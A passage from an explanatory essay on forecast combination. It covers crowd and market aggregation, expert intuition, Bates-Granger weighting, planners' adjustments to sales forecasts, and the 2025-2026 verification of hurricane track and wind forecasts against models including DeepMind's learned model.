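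Page's $B$ is the average bias, $\text{Var}$ the average variance of the individual errors and $\text{Cov}$ the average covariance between pairs of them. As the crowd grows, the variance term shrinks toward zero, but the bias and covariance terms remain. If forecasters are unbiased and their errors have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasts has an expected squared error of 55. Adding more forecasters could lower it only to 50, which two forecasters would reach if their errors were independent.

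This is the main difficulty for crowds that forecast weather, because nearly everyone in them has looked at the same few models. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) uses the identity to show that when people converge, the change in the average individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in the spread. If the first three forecasters all replace their own estimates with a model's 115 knots, the average individual error falls from 967 to 225, so most of them have become more accurate by copying. But the spread falls from 867 to zero, and the crowd's error rises from 100 to 225. Anyone who averages their estimates now gets the model's forecast back, and the agreement among the three is not independent support for it.

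*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) offers a partial remedy when a poll has no track record. The organiser asks people for their own estimate and for their guess at the average of everyone else's. People's guesses about others rely on shared knowledge, so the difference between the two averages hints at what they know privately. The method's estimate is three times the average forecast minus twice the average guess. If people forecast 90 knots on average and their average guess for others is 94, the corrected estimate is 82 knots. The method cannot help a crowd that has merely copied its forecasts, because that crowd has no private knowledge to draw out.

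This arithmetic does not apply directly to a betting market, because the market's price is not an average of its traders' beliefs. The argument that errors cancel supports polls of forecasters, while the information argument mainly supports markets.

### Practice and feedback

A single experienced forecaster may also deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. The two psychologists expected to disagree about when to trust expert intuition, but they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats intuition as recognition, in which a cue calls up a pattern from memory. Intuition is reliable when the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

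Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, so Kahneman and Klein are not surprised that Tetlock's experts did poorly. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands. People cannot tell by introspection whether their intuition is reliable, so a forecaster's confidence is poor evidence of accuracy.

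Rain is the classic case that meets both conditions, since it has visible precursors and the forecaster learns the result within a day. US forecasters began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, tested 14 of them in St. Louis from November 1972 to March 1973. Each forecaster on public duty gave the chance of measurable rain or snow at individual gauges and on average across the metropolitan area, for three twelve-hour periods at a time. The 771 sets of forecasts were well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, also found good calibration in rain and temperature forecasts from several US programmes.

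The St. Louis forecasters also gave the chance that rain would fall on at least one of 20 gauges around the city, a forecast they did not normally issue. Their probabilities were considerably too low. They were judging the same weather on the same shift, so they lacked practice with the question. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and give the example that weather forecasters do better on routine temperature and rain than on hail.

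Calibration alone does not show that the forecasters knew more than a model would have. The conditions that train an expert also help to train a formula. According to Kahneman and Klein, a formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and circumstances that will not soon change. Daily rainfall at an airport gauge meets all three requirements. The argument from experience is stronger where experts can see the cues but nobody has recorded enough cases to fit an equation, as with fire commanders. However, Grove and Meehl's meta-analysis left out weather forecasting, so it is not direct evidence about experts who learn every day whether they were right.

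### What the tournaments found

Researchers have also tested how to choose and combine forecasters. Between 2011 and 2015 the research agency of the US intelligence community, IARPA, funded five university teams to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, which relied on volunteers, won every year. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, who include members of that team, describe what helped:

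- Volunteers were more accurate if they reasoned well with patterns and numbers, knew more about politics and were willing to consider evidence against their own views. Frequent small updates were another good sign.
- Online training in matters such as base rates and overconfidence improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent a year.
- Teams of 10 to 15 people who shared news and argued online beat people working alone in all four years.
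- The project put the best 2 percent each year, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own.
- The combined forecast gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

The project also pushed the combined probability away from 50 percent, for instance from 70 to 90. This step, called extremizing, corrects a flaw in averaging. Suppose ten forecasters see a model forecast of 100 knots, and each has a different piece of evidence that justifies adding 2 knots. Each forecasts 102, so the average is 102, although all the evidence together justifies 120. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) makes the general point that averaging gives shared information its proper weight and private information too little. Extremizing therefore helped most with large crowds of people working alone. It did nothing for the superforecaster teams, whose members had already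 shared what they knew, and it should do nothing for a crowd whose only information is the same model forecast.

A market can avoid this problem because the second trader starts from a price that already reflects the first trader's evidence. *Crowds Believe in You* cites a large tournament in which market prices beat the simple average of people's forecasts. But Mellers and colleagues found that the best-weighted polls often matched or beat markets, which suggests that much of the markets' advantage comes from how they combine information.

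More than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and selection came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgements. Dawes's equations also removed noise from judges' decisions, so the tournament methods work partly by making people's judgements more consistent, like a formula's. The contest didn't compare people with good models, because the Good Judgment Project had no statistical forecasts for most of its questions. Each civil war, for example, happens only once and has few close precedents to fit a model to.

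Speed is the other reason to doubt that these results carry over to hazards. Tournament questions typically resolved within twelve months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, so forecasters had time to read, argue and revise. A hurricane crowd would have only the six hours between official forecasts. If a hundred volunteers each update once a week at random times, only three or four will do so in that time. The organiser would have to either rely on those few forecasts or include older ones made before the storm turned.

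Markets cope better because one well-informed trader can move a price within minutes. The 3 percent of Polymarket accounts that did most to correct prices also tended to react first to news. But a small market on a local flood may have no such trader active overnight, in which case its price will still reflect the previous evening's forecast.

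## The case for combining models and judgement

The first two views are partly compatible. Grove and Meehl allowed that experts sometimes know a decisive fact that a model omits, such as a broken leg, and traders who beat a public model have usually started from that model. Supporters of a third view conclude that forecasters should ask how much weight each source deserves, and that the best forecasts will usually combine them. Their argument rests on a short calculation that the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published in 1969.

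### How much weight each forecast deserves

Suppose that two forecasts of the same quantity are right on average. Their errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, called error spreads here, and a correlation of $\rho$. If the first forecast gets weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the mixture's errors have the variance

$$\sigma_c^2 = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

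and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Take a model that forecasts a storm's wind with an error spread of 10 knots, a forecaster with a spread of 12, and a correlation of 0.5. The model's weight is 84/124, or about 0.68, and the forecaster's is 0.32. The mixture has a spread of about 9.3 knots, smaller than either source's. The correlation matters a great deal, as the same two sources show at other values:

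| Correlation | Model's weight | Forecaster's weight | Spread of best mixture | Spread of plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.88 | −0.88 | 9.4 | 10.9 |

The forecaster should get no weight when the correlation between the two sources' errors reaches 10/12, the ratio of their spreads, and negative weight above that. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain in *Too similar to combine?* that two sources that share most of their errors tend to miss on the same side, with the weaker one missing by more. The best combination therefore lies past the better forecast, away from the weaker one. Negative weights are seldom useful in practice because the best weights are so unstable. At a correlation of 0.95, two sources with spreads of 10 deserve equal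 weights, but if one spread is really 11, the weights become 1.38 and −0.38.

A less accurate source can therefore be the more useful one to add. A forecaster with a spread of 15 knots, whose errors were uncorrelated with the model's, would reduce the mixture's spread to 8.3 knots. The 12-knot forecaster, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the model's, reduces it only to 9.3 knots.

Bates and Granger used monthly airline passenger miles for 1953. In their table, which Liu and Vasnev (2026) reproduce in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, two statistical methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and a simple average of their forecasts had 150. One year of one series proves little, and neither method involved a person's judgement, but the example started a literature that now includes thousands of papers.

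### Ways of combining

A plain average of forecasts needs no record of past errors and is surprisingly hard to beat. *Combining forecasts* (2001) reports that in 30 comparisons, equal-weight averages had errors about 12.5 percent smaller than those of the typical single forecast (range 3 to 24 percent). The typical forecast is a modest standard, but a fair one for anyone who can't tell in advance which source will be best. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews fifty years of research and describes the puzzle that plain averages often beat elaborate weights that should in theory do better.

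Much of the answer is that the weights come from a limited record of past errors. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the cost of estimating them, which is an addition to the mixture's error variance:

$$\text{var}(\hat w)\,\text{var}(f_1-f_2)$$

In the storm example at a correlation of 0.5, the best weights give a variance of 87, compared with 91 for the plain average. Estimating those weights from $n$ independent past cases adds roughly $87/n$ to the variance. Fitted weights therefore need more than 22 independent cases to beat the plain average, and a hurricane season may have only ten or so storms.

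A common compromise is to ignore the correlation and weight each source in inverse proportion to its past mean squared error. In the storm example, this gives weights of 0.59 and 0.41 and a spread of 9.4 knots, very near the best possible. According to Wang and colleagues, early studies across many series found that this worked better than estimating the correlations. A corrected consensus first removes each model's repeated errors. The National Weather Service (2026) builds its National Blend of Models this way, calibrating each model against recent observations and then giving more weight to those that have lately done better. The hurricane centre's HCCA consensus follows the same principle. Experts set some of the Blend's weights, including those for the chance of rain, because there is no analysis of that quantity to score the models against.

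People can also supply a model's inputs, as Dawes's doctors did when they coded biopsies for a regression. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) traces to the 1970s a Bayesian approach, in which the analyst treats an expert's statement as evidence and uses past cases to judge how strong it is. Suppose a model gives a 20 percent chance of a flood, and a forecaster who has raised the alarm before 60 percent of past floods, and on 10 percent of other days, raises it now. The combined chance is

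$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.1} = 0.6$$

If the forecaster raised the alarm because of the model, this counts the same evidence twice. To avoid this, the analyst should take the 60 and 10 percent figures from past days when the model's forecast was similar.

### When people change a model's forecast

Most forecasters combine models and judgement less formally, by looking at the model's output and changing it. Companies that forecast sales have kept good records of this. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts from four such companies. Software projected each product's sales from past sales, and planners then altered the numbers to allow for events such as a coming promotion. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones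 often made the forecasts less accurate.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that planners need a solid reason to risk a large change to a forecast, but often made small ones to show that they were doing their job or to hedge when their information was unreliable. Consistent with this, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) found in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* that the three manufacturers' larger upward changes were in the right direction 74 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the smaller ones. For downward changes, the figures were 79 and 63 percent.

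Upward changes did much worse than downward ones because planners overestimated good news. The manufacturers' average percentage error rose from 29 to 40 percent after upward changes and fell from 47 to 27 percent after downward ones. The median error fell slightly even for upward changes, so a minority of large overshoots caused the rise in the average. Overall, the planners' changes cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and Fildes and Goodwin calculate that a ban on upward changes would have increased that reduction to more than 20 points.

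The retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than demand itself, which helps explain why their upward changes doubled the average error from 32 to 65 percent. A flood forecaster who deliberately leans towards caution would also score badly on this measure.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a later study of about 147,000 forecasts, found that planners' changes typically helped for only just over half of products. It found little sign that planners made good use of facts the software lacked, which is the main reason for letting people intervene. A statistical correction for the planners' bias did improve the adjusted forecasts, so a formula can be useful after a person adjusts the forecast as well as before.

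Weather forecasters' changes to MOS followed the same pattern, with the largest ones helping most. The sales results probably overstate the value of human judgement, however, because the software's forecasts were poor. At the retailer, a forecast that repeated last week's sales beat both the software and the planners. Weather guidance is far better, so forecasters have less room to improve it.

### Models that make the same mistakes

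A large collection of models can contain very little variety. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) compared the errors of models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts from many research teams for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The average correlation between the errors of any two models forecasting weekly cases was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into four groups, the average within groups was 0.91. They attribute this similarity to the small set of methods teams used and to shared data, since most teams relied on the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Each team also tuned its own models for accuracy, which pushed teams towards the same solutions.

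Page's formula for a crowd's expected error also applies to models. If 28 unbiased models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average has an error spread 0.78 times that of a single model, and adding more models could not reduce this below 0.77. Averaging just two such models would reduce it to 0.71 if their errors were independent.

The Hub's actual record for deaths, from April 2020 to November 2021, is in line with this. The ensemble's error was 66 percent of the error of a baseline that repeats the latest count, compared with 67 percent for the best of the 28 models and 87 percent for the median model. Dudley and Eisenberg stress how small the gain over the best model was. That seems harsh, since nobody knew in April 2020 which model would turn out best, and the ensemble's error was 24 percent lower than the median model's. They also overstate what independent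 models could achieve. In their toy example, they divide the error by 28, so 28 weak models with independent errors reach 3 percent of the baseline's error. Averaging divides the variance by 28 but the error only by the square root of 28, so the right figure is about 18 percent.

They propose rewarding models for what each adds to the ensemble, and *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) ranks epidemic models on that basis. Changing the weights is a separate matter, and *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) recommends first getting evidence of stable performance in real time, to avoid disrupting the health officials who use the forecasts.

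AI language models, like forecasters, make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, so three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The human forecasting community in that study was more accurate than the best language model, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161.

### What an average can hide

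If half the models predict that a hurricane will hit Haiti and half predict Jamaica, the average track runs through the open water between them, where no model forecasts the storm will go. Averaging probabilities instead of positions avoids this by giving each island a 50 percent chance. But an agency that publishes a single track still has to choose one.

Averaging also dilutes the forecast of a lone model that is right. If one model in five forecasts ten inches of rain and the others two, the average is 3.6 inches. The National Weather Service acknowledges in its notes on the Blend that blending "mutes signals of major events from individual inputs, by design". Lone outliers are usually wrong, so the average is more accurate over a season, but a missed flood counts as only one bad day in a season's score. According to the notes, correcting the Blend for extremes would take long records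 that do not yet exist at the necessary scale. For now forecasters start from the Blend and edit it, although the Weather Service eventually wants it to be the main forecast so that staff spend less time on routine work.

Turning points are harder still. When conditions change unexpectedly during the forecast period, most forecasts fail in the same direction, so averaging them helps little (Hendry and Clements, 2002, *Pooling of Forecasts*). Bates and Granger's combined forecast was too high every month from May to December 1953. Liu and Vasnev found that adding half of the previous month's error to each forecast would have cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a bigger gain than averaging had produced. They found that the correction also often materially improved the accuracy of economic forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. But it depends on quick feedback, and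 for a five-day storm forecast, the latest known error comes from a forecast issued five days ago.

Weights based on past performance can make the lag worse, since they favour whichever models did best before the turn. Hendry and Clements show that a forecast that adds nothing to the others in stable times can become the best one after a shift. Supporters of combining can take this as a reason to keep an unusual method in the mix, but a plain average then loses accuracy in every quiet period. The evidence on combining is also mixed. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* cites a 2005 re-examination of the M3 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, in which the one combination beat two of its three components only a little more than half the time.

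### Where the three views part

All three views make claims about a weight that researchers can estimate. Let $c$ be the best corrected average of the models, $h$ the forecast a person issued after reading it, and $y$ the outcome. A regression of the average's error on the person's change,

$$y - c = \beta\,(h-c) + \varepsilon$$

gives $\beta$, the weight that the person's forecast deserves. If a forecaster raises a wind forecast by 10 knots and $\beta$ is 0.5, the agency should have raised it by 5. The views disagree about the likely size of $\beta$ in four situations.

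- Does judgement add accuracy once forecasters have read the models? A $\beta$ near zero over several seasons would favour the models, and one near 1 the forecasters. A value in between supports combining only if the resulting mixture also beats both on later cases.
- Do crowds hold information that models lack? The test is to set a market price or a poll beside a weighted mix of all the public forecasts available at the same hour. A crowd with no weight in the regression is repeating the guidance, and a crowd that makes the public mix redundant has won outright. If both keep a positive weight, a user should combine them.
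- Do human reactions defeat models? Storms take no notice of forecasts, but people who hear that an epidemic is growing may stay at home. Models would pass this test if their errors around turning points were no larger than informed people's. Judgement would win if people saw the turns earlier without also predicting turns that never came. Combining would need each source to do better in a phase that forecasters can recognise at the time.
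- What happens when events are rare? It would count for models if a simple rate of past events, pooled over many places, scored as well as specialists. Specialists would have to raise their probabilities before real events and not before false alarms. The case for combining would be a pool of experts, or a model using their estimates, that beats both. This is the hardest of the four to settle, since fitted weights in the storm example needed more than 22 independent cases to beat a plain average, and few volcanoes have erupted that often since scientists began monitoring them.

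## Do hurricane forecasters still improve on the best models?

Hurricane forecasts are a good test of whether people add accuracy after reading the models, because the National Hurricane Center scores its official forecasts every year against the guidance its staff had at the time. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025 the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as skillful as the best consensus products and slightly more skillful than the best single physics-based model, the ECMWF's. That comparison left out Google DeepMind's learned model, which forecasters first used in 2025. Its track forecasts beat the official ones at most lead times.

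### Three hours to make a forecast

Each forecast cycle starts at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 or 18:00 Greenwich time, and the centre publishes its forecast three hours later. In that time a forecaster estimates the storm's current position, motion and strength, reads the guidance, and sets the forecast for eight lead times between 12 and 120 hours. The forecaster also estimates how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots reach on each side of the storm.

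The newest global model runs miss this deadline, and the output of DeepMind's model arrives about six and a half hours after the starting hour. Forecasters therefore work from the shifted "early" versions. For a cycle that starts at 12:00 and a run that started at 06:00, the shifted position $h$ hours ahead is

$$P_{\text{early}}(h) = P_{06}(h+6) + \big(O - P_{06}(6)\big)$$

where $P_{06}(k)$ is the position that the old run forecast for $k$ hours after its own start, and $O$ is the storm's actual position at 12:00. If the old run had the storm 15 miles too far west at 12:00, the centre moves the rest of its track 15 miles east. It corrects the wind speed to match the latest estimate too, and it will use a run up to 12 hours old if nothing newer has arrived.

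The shift accounts for the storm's new position and strength, but not for other information from the past six hours, such as a change in the shape of the storm's core on a satellite image. Forecasters have that information, and it should help them most on the first day and less after that, as knowing about fresh snow did for the temperature forecasters who beat MOS.

### What goes into the guidance

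Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, so a global model with a fairly coarse grid can forecast its path well. The storm's strength also depends on processes in and around its core, which a coarse grid can't represent in detail, and a grid fine enough for the core takes too much computing power to run over a very large area. Agencies have therefore relied on global physics-based models, such as the GFS and the ECMWF model, mainly for track. They run regional models for wind speed, such as HAFS, the Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System of the US weather agency NOAA. HCCA, the corrected consensus, combines other models' forecasts and contains no physics of its own.

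*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's model, which forecasts track and wind speed together on a grid with cells about 28 kilometres wide. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at the starting hour and six hours earlier, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats the step on its own output until the forecast reaches 15 days. The team trained it on about 20 terabytes of ECMWF analyses and about 10 megabytes of data on nearly 5,000 past storms.

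The small archive matters because analyses on such a grid understate a hurricane's strongest winds. Alet and colleagues turned each storm's record into maps of its centre, wind speed and size on the model's grid. The network learned to predict these maps along with the weather, so it could link large-scale patterns with a 130-knot storm even where the analyses showed much weaker winds.

The team trained the network to minimise the continuous ranked probability score. For runs $X$ and $X'$ of the same forecast and an outcome $y$, this is

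$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

The first term is the runs' average miss and the second is half the average gap between two runs. If two runs forecast 90 and 110 knots and the wind turns out to be 100, the average miss is 10 and half the gap is 10, so the score is 10 minus 10, or 0. Two runs that both forecast 90 would score 10. The network therefore scores best when the spread of its runs roughly matches the real uncertainty. The forecast the hurricane centre calls GDMI is the average of the model's runs (50 in 2025) after the shift in time.

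Alet and colleagues tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024, each time training it only on data from before the test year. Its average track error at five days was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The ensemble's error reached 230 kilometres after about three and three-quarter days, so the learned model could forecast about 30 hours further ahead with the same accuracy.

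Several hurricane centre staff co-wrote the paper, including John Cangialosi, the first author of the centre's verification reports. James Franklin, a retired branch chief there, is also a co-author, and his running totals provide most of the scores for 2026. So people who score the model also helped to present it, but the scoring rules are older than the model, which leaves little room for favouritism.

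### Track errors in 2025

These are the average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles, on the cases for which every model in the comparison had a forecast:

| Basin and lead time | Official | GDMI | HCCA | ECMWF | GFS | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 193 |
| Atlantic, 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 170 |
| Atlantic, 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 135 |
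| Atlantic, 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 78 |
| Atlantic, 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 12 hours | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 21.1 | 19.1 | 180 |
| Eastern Pacific, 24 hours | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.1 | 30.0 | 157 |
| Eastern Pacific, 48 hours | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 116 |
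| Eastern Pacific, 72 hours | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 96 hours | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 | 99.8 | 119.0 | 66 |
| Eastern Pacific, 120 hours | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 136.1 | 159.1 | 49 |

The official forecasts beat both of these physics-based models at every lead time in both basins, and they beat HCCA in the Atlantic at every lead time except the longest. Over the whole Atlantic season, including the two early storms for which GDMI was not available, the official error rose from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at five days. It was below the average of the previous five seasons at every lead time.

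Cangialosi and colleagues describe GDMI's Atlantic advantage over the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours as slight. It was less than a mile at 12 hours but 15 miles, or 18 percent, at 72 hours. Interpolation between the official errors at 60 and 72 hours suggests that GDMI's three-day forecast was as accurate as an official forecast made about 63 hours ahead, so it gave roughly nine hours' more notice. By comparison, the official three-day error was only 5 percent below its average for the previous five seasons.

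In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters set records for accuracy at lead times from 24 to 120 hours, helped by storms that were somewhat easier to forecast than usual. GDMI was still more accurate than they were from 48 hours on, and its four-day error was 27 percent smaller.

GDMI clearly outperformed the physics-based models in the eastern Pacific, and in the Atlantic up to about three days ahead. At five days in the Atlantic, the ECMWF model was about as accurate as GDMI, but the GFS did far worse, with an error only 16 percent below that of the CLIPER5 baseline. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) attributes much of the GFS's poor performance to Hurricane Melissa, which the model wrongly forecast to turn away before reaching Jamaica. Melissa alone raised the GFS's Atlantic errors four to seven days ahead by roughly 20 to 30 percent.

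According to NOAA, the official forecast issued four days before Melissa's landfall had a major hurricane crossing western Jamaica and missed the storm's position by only 11 nautical miles. The forecasters contributed by rejecting the GFS when steering winds were weak and model forecasts varied widely. But GDMI's track errors for the storm were comparable to the official ones or slightly smaller, so a user who followed GDMI would have done about as well.

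The official forecast might still deserve some weight beside GDMI. A mixture of the two would have beaten GDMI alone if the correlation between their errors was below the ratio of GDMI's error spread to the official forecast's. For three-day Atlantic forecasts that ratio is about 66.5/81.4, or 0.82, if average misses can stand in for spreads. A correlation that high is plausible, because the forecasters had seen GDMI's forecasts and those of most other models.

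### Wind speed and rapid intensification

Forecasters did better on wind speed. The average errors for 2025, in knots, were:

| Basin and lead time | Official | GDMI | HCCA | HAFS | ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 12 hours | 6.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| Atlantic, 48 hours | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 15.5 | 24.3 |
| Atlantic, 72 hours | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 29.6 |
| Atlantic, 120 hours | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 21.8 | 35.3 |
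| Eastern Pacific, 12 hours | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Eastern Pacific, 48 hours | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 18.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 72 hours | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 20.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 120 hours | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 26.0 |

In the centre's final figures for Atlantic wind forecasts, GDMI had a smaller error than the official forecast at 36, 48 and 60 hours, by 0.5 to 0.8 knots, and tied with it at 72 hours. The official forecast was better at the other four lead times. These results are less favourable to GDMI than Local 10's report, which put it ahead across most forecast periods. The official forecast's largest proportional advantage, 14 percent, came at 12 hours, which fits the idea that forecasters gain most from observations newer than the model runs.

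In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast beat GDMI at every lead time. HCCA was about as good as the official forecast, and HAFS had the smallest errors at four and five days. So the regional physics-based models were still useful for forecasting wind speed in 2025, even though GDMI had overtaken them at most lead times in the Atlantic.

The hardest part of a wind forecast is predicting rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in the strongest wind within 24 hours. It can leave a coast facing a much stronger storm than people prepared for. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, affecting about 10 percent of the centre's forecasts. The centre scores these cases with the critical success index, also called the threat score.

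Suppose rapid intensification occurs 12 times. A forecaster who predicts it 10 times and is right 6 times scores 6/16, or 0.375, because it was forecast, observed or both on 16 occasions. A model that predicts it only twice and is right both times scores 2/12, or 0.17.

For storms from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts detected more episodes and had a higher index than the models in both basins. In its Atlantic comparison, the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview* puts GDMI about level with HWRF, an older regional physics-based model, and behind the official forecast. The official Atlantic forecasts also had smaller wind errors than the models during these episodes at almost every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, some regional and consensus models did better than the forecasters beyond 36 hours, but there were few cases.

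Forecasters probably succeed partly because GDMI and HCCA are averages. If half of an ensemble's runs strengthen a storm by 40 knots in a day and the other half leave it unchanged, the average rises by 20 knots, too little to count as rapid intensification. A forecaster can look at the storm and choose one of the two outcomes. The full set of runs may be a better guide than their average. According to Local 10, DeepMind's ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead in 2025, but it struggled at shorter lead times, when the forecasters' view of the storm is most useful.

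Forecasters still make serious mistakes in these cases. In 2025 they underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it struck southern Mexico, and they predicted that Jerry, in the Atlantic, would strengthen when it did not.

DeepMind's results on wind speed also do not carry over to learned models in general. The ECMWF's learned model, the AIFS, had smaller track errors than the official forecast over both basins in 2025, but its wind forecasts had no skill. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that the AIFS underestimated storms' winds by almost 29 knots on average.

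The coarse grid is one cause, and the way the ECMWF trained the model is another. Training a model to make a single forecast with the smallest possible error leads it to average the possible outcomes. Suppose the wind will reach 120 knots in one of two neighbouring cells and 40 in the other, and either cell is equally likely to have the stronger wind. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 80 knots in both cells, which is 40 knots below the storm's peak.

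Maier-Gerber and colleagues kept the AIFS and trained a smaller system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict its errors. On the 2025 storms, which they had held back from training, this cut the average wind error by about two-thirds, to around 11 knots. The difference from the error of Google's model was not statistically significant. During rapid intensification the error fell from about 70 knots to 23, although every system still underestimated some of the peaks. The team had not yet run the correction in real time when they published in August 2026.

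### The 2026 season

All the scores for 2026 are preliminary. The centre published its final report on 2025 at the end of March 2026, so its final report on 2026 is probably some months away.

Franklin's totals up to 6 September, which Local 10 published, pool the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. GDMI's track errors were smaller than the official forecast's, by as much as 30 percent at five days. GDMI was about as accurate as the official forecast on wind speed, and HCCA was more accurate than both.

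The pooled figures depend heavily on Pacific storms. The eastern Pacific ended the season with 20 named storms and eight major hurricanes, as Commander reported, against ten named storms in the Atlantic. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) dates the Atlantic's first hurricane to 7 October, a month after Franklin's cut-off. GDMI's advantage at four and five days in 2025 also came from the Pacific, so the September scores give little evidence of whether GDMI has improved at those lead times in the Atlantic.

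That October hurricane was Isaias, which struck near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on 9 October with winds of 105 mph. The physics-based models had tended to predict a weaker, slower storm coming ashore farther west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) presents early scores from the company HurriLab. Its founder, Wallace Hogsett, was until recently the hurricane centre's science officer and is a co-author of the DeepMind paper. HurriLab used the energy score, which replaces the differences in the CRPS formula with distances on the map.

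DeepMind's ensembles scored best, followed by the learned ensembles from the ECMWF and NOAA, with the physics-based ensembles well behind. The physics-based ensembles had track errors more than double the five-year average and predicted the storm's arrival at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's forecast of the landfall time was accurate to within a few hours.

HurriLab compared ensembles and did not score the official forecast. On the morning of 7 October, the centre's forecasters moved their track east but kept it west of both GDMI and HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). That evening they were still giving those two more weight than the other guidance. In hindsight they were right to move east and could have moved sooner. The official forecast of the storm's wind speed did beat GDMI's, the centre's director,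 Michael Brennan, told Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. In Franklin's mid-October totals for the season, GDMI was still ahead of the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

These results seem to conflict with Hogsett's statement in the National Weather Service interview that the official forecast is "the most skillful and consistent", surpassing any single model. At most lead times, the official track forecast did not surpass every individual model in the centre's own 2025 figures. The claim that it is more consistent has better support.

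### Accuracy or steadiness

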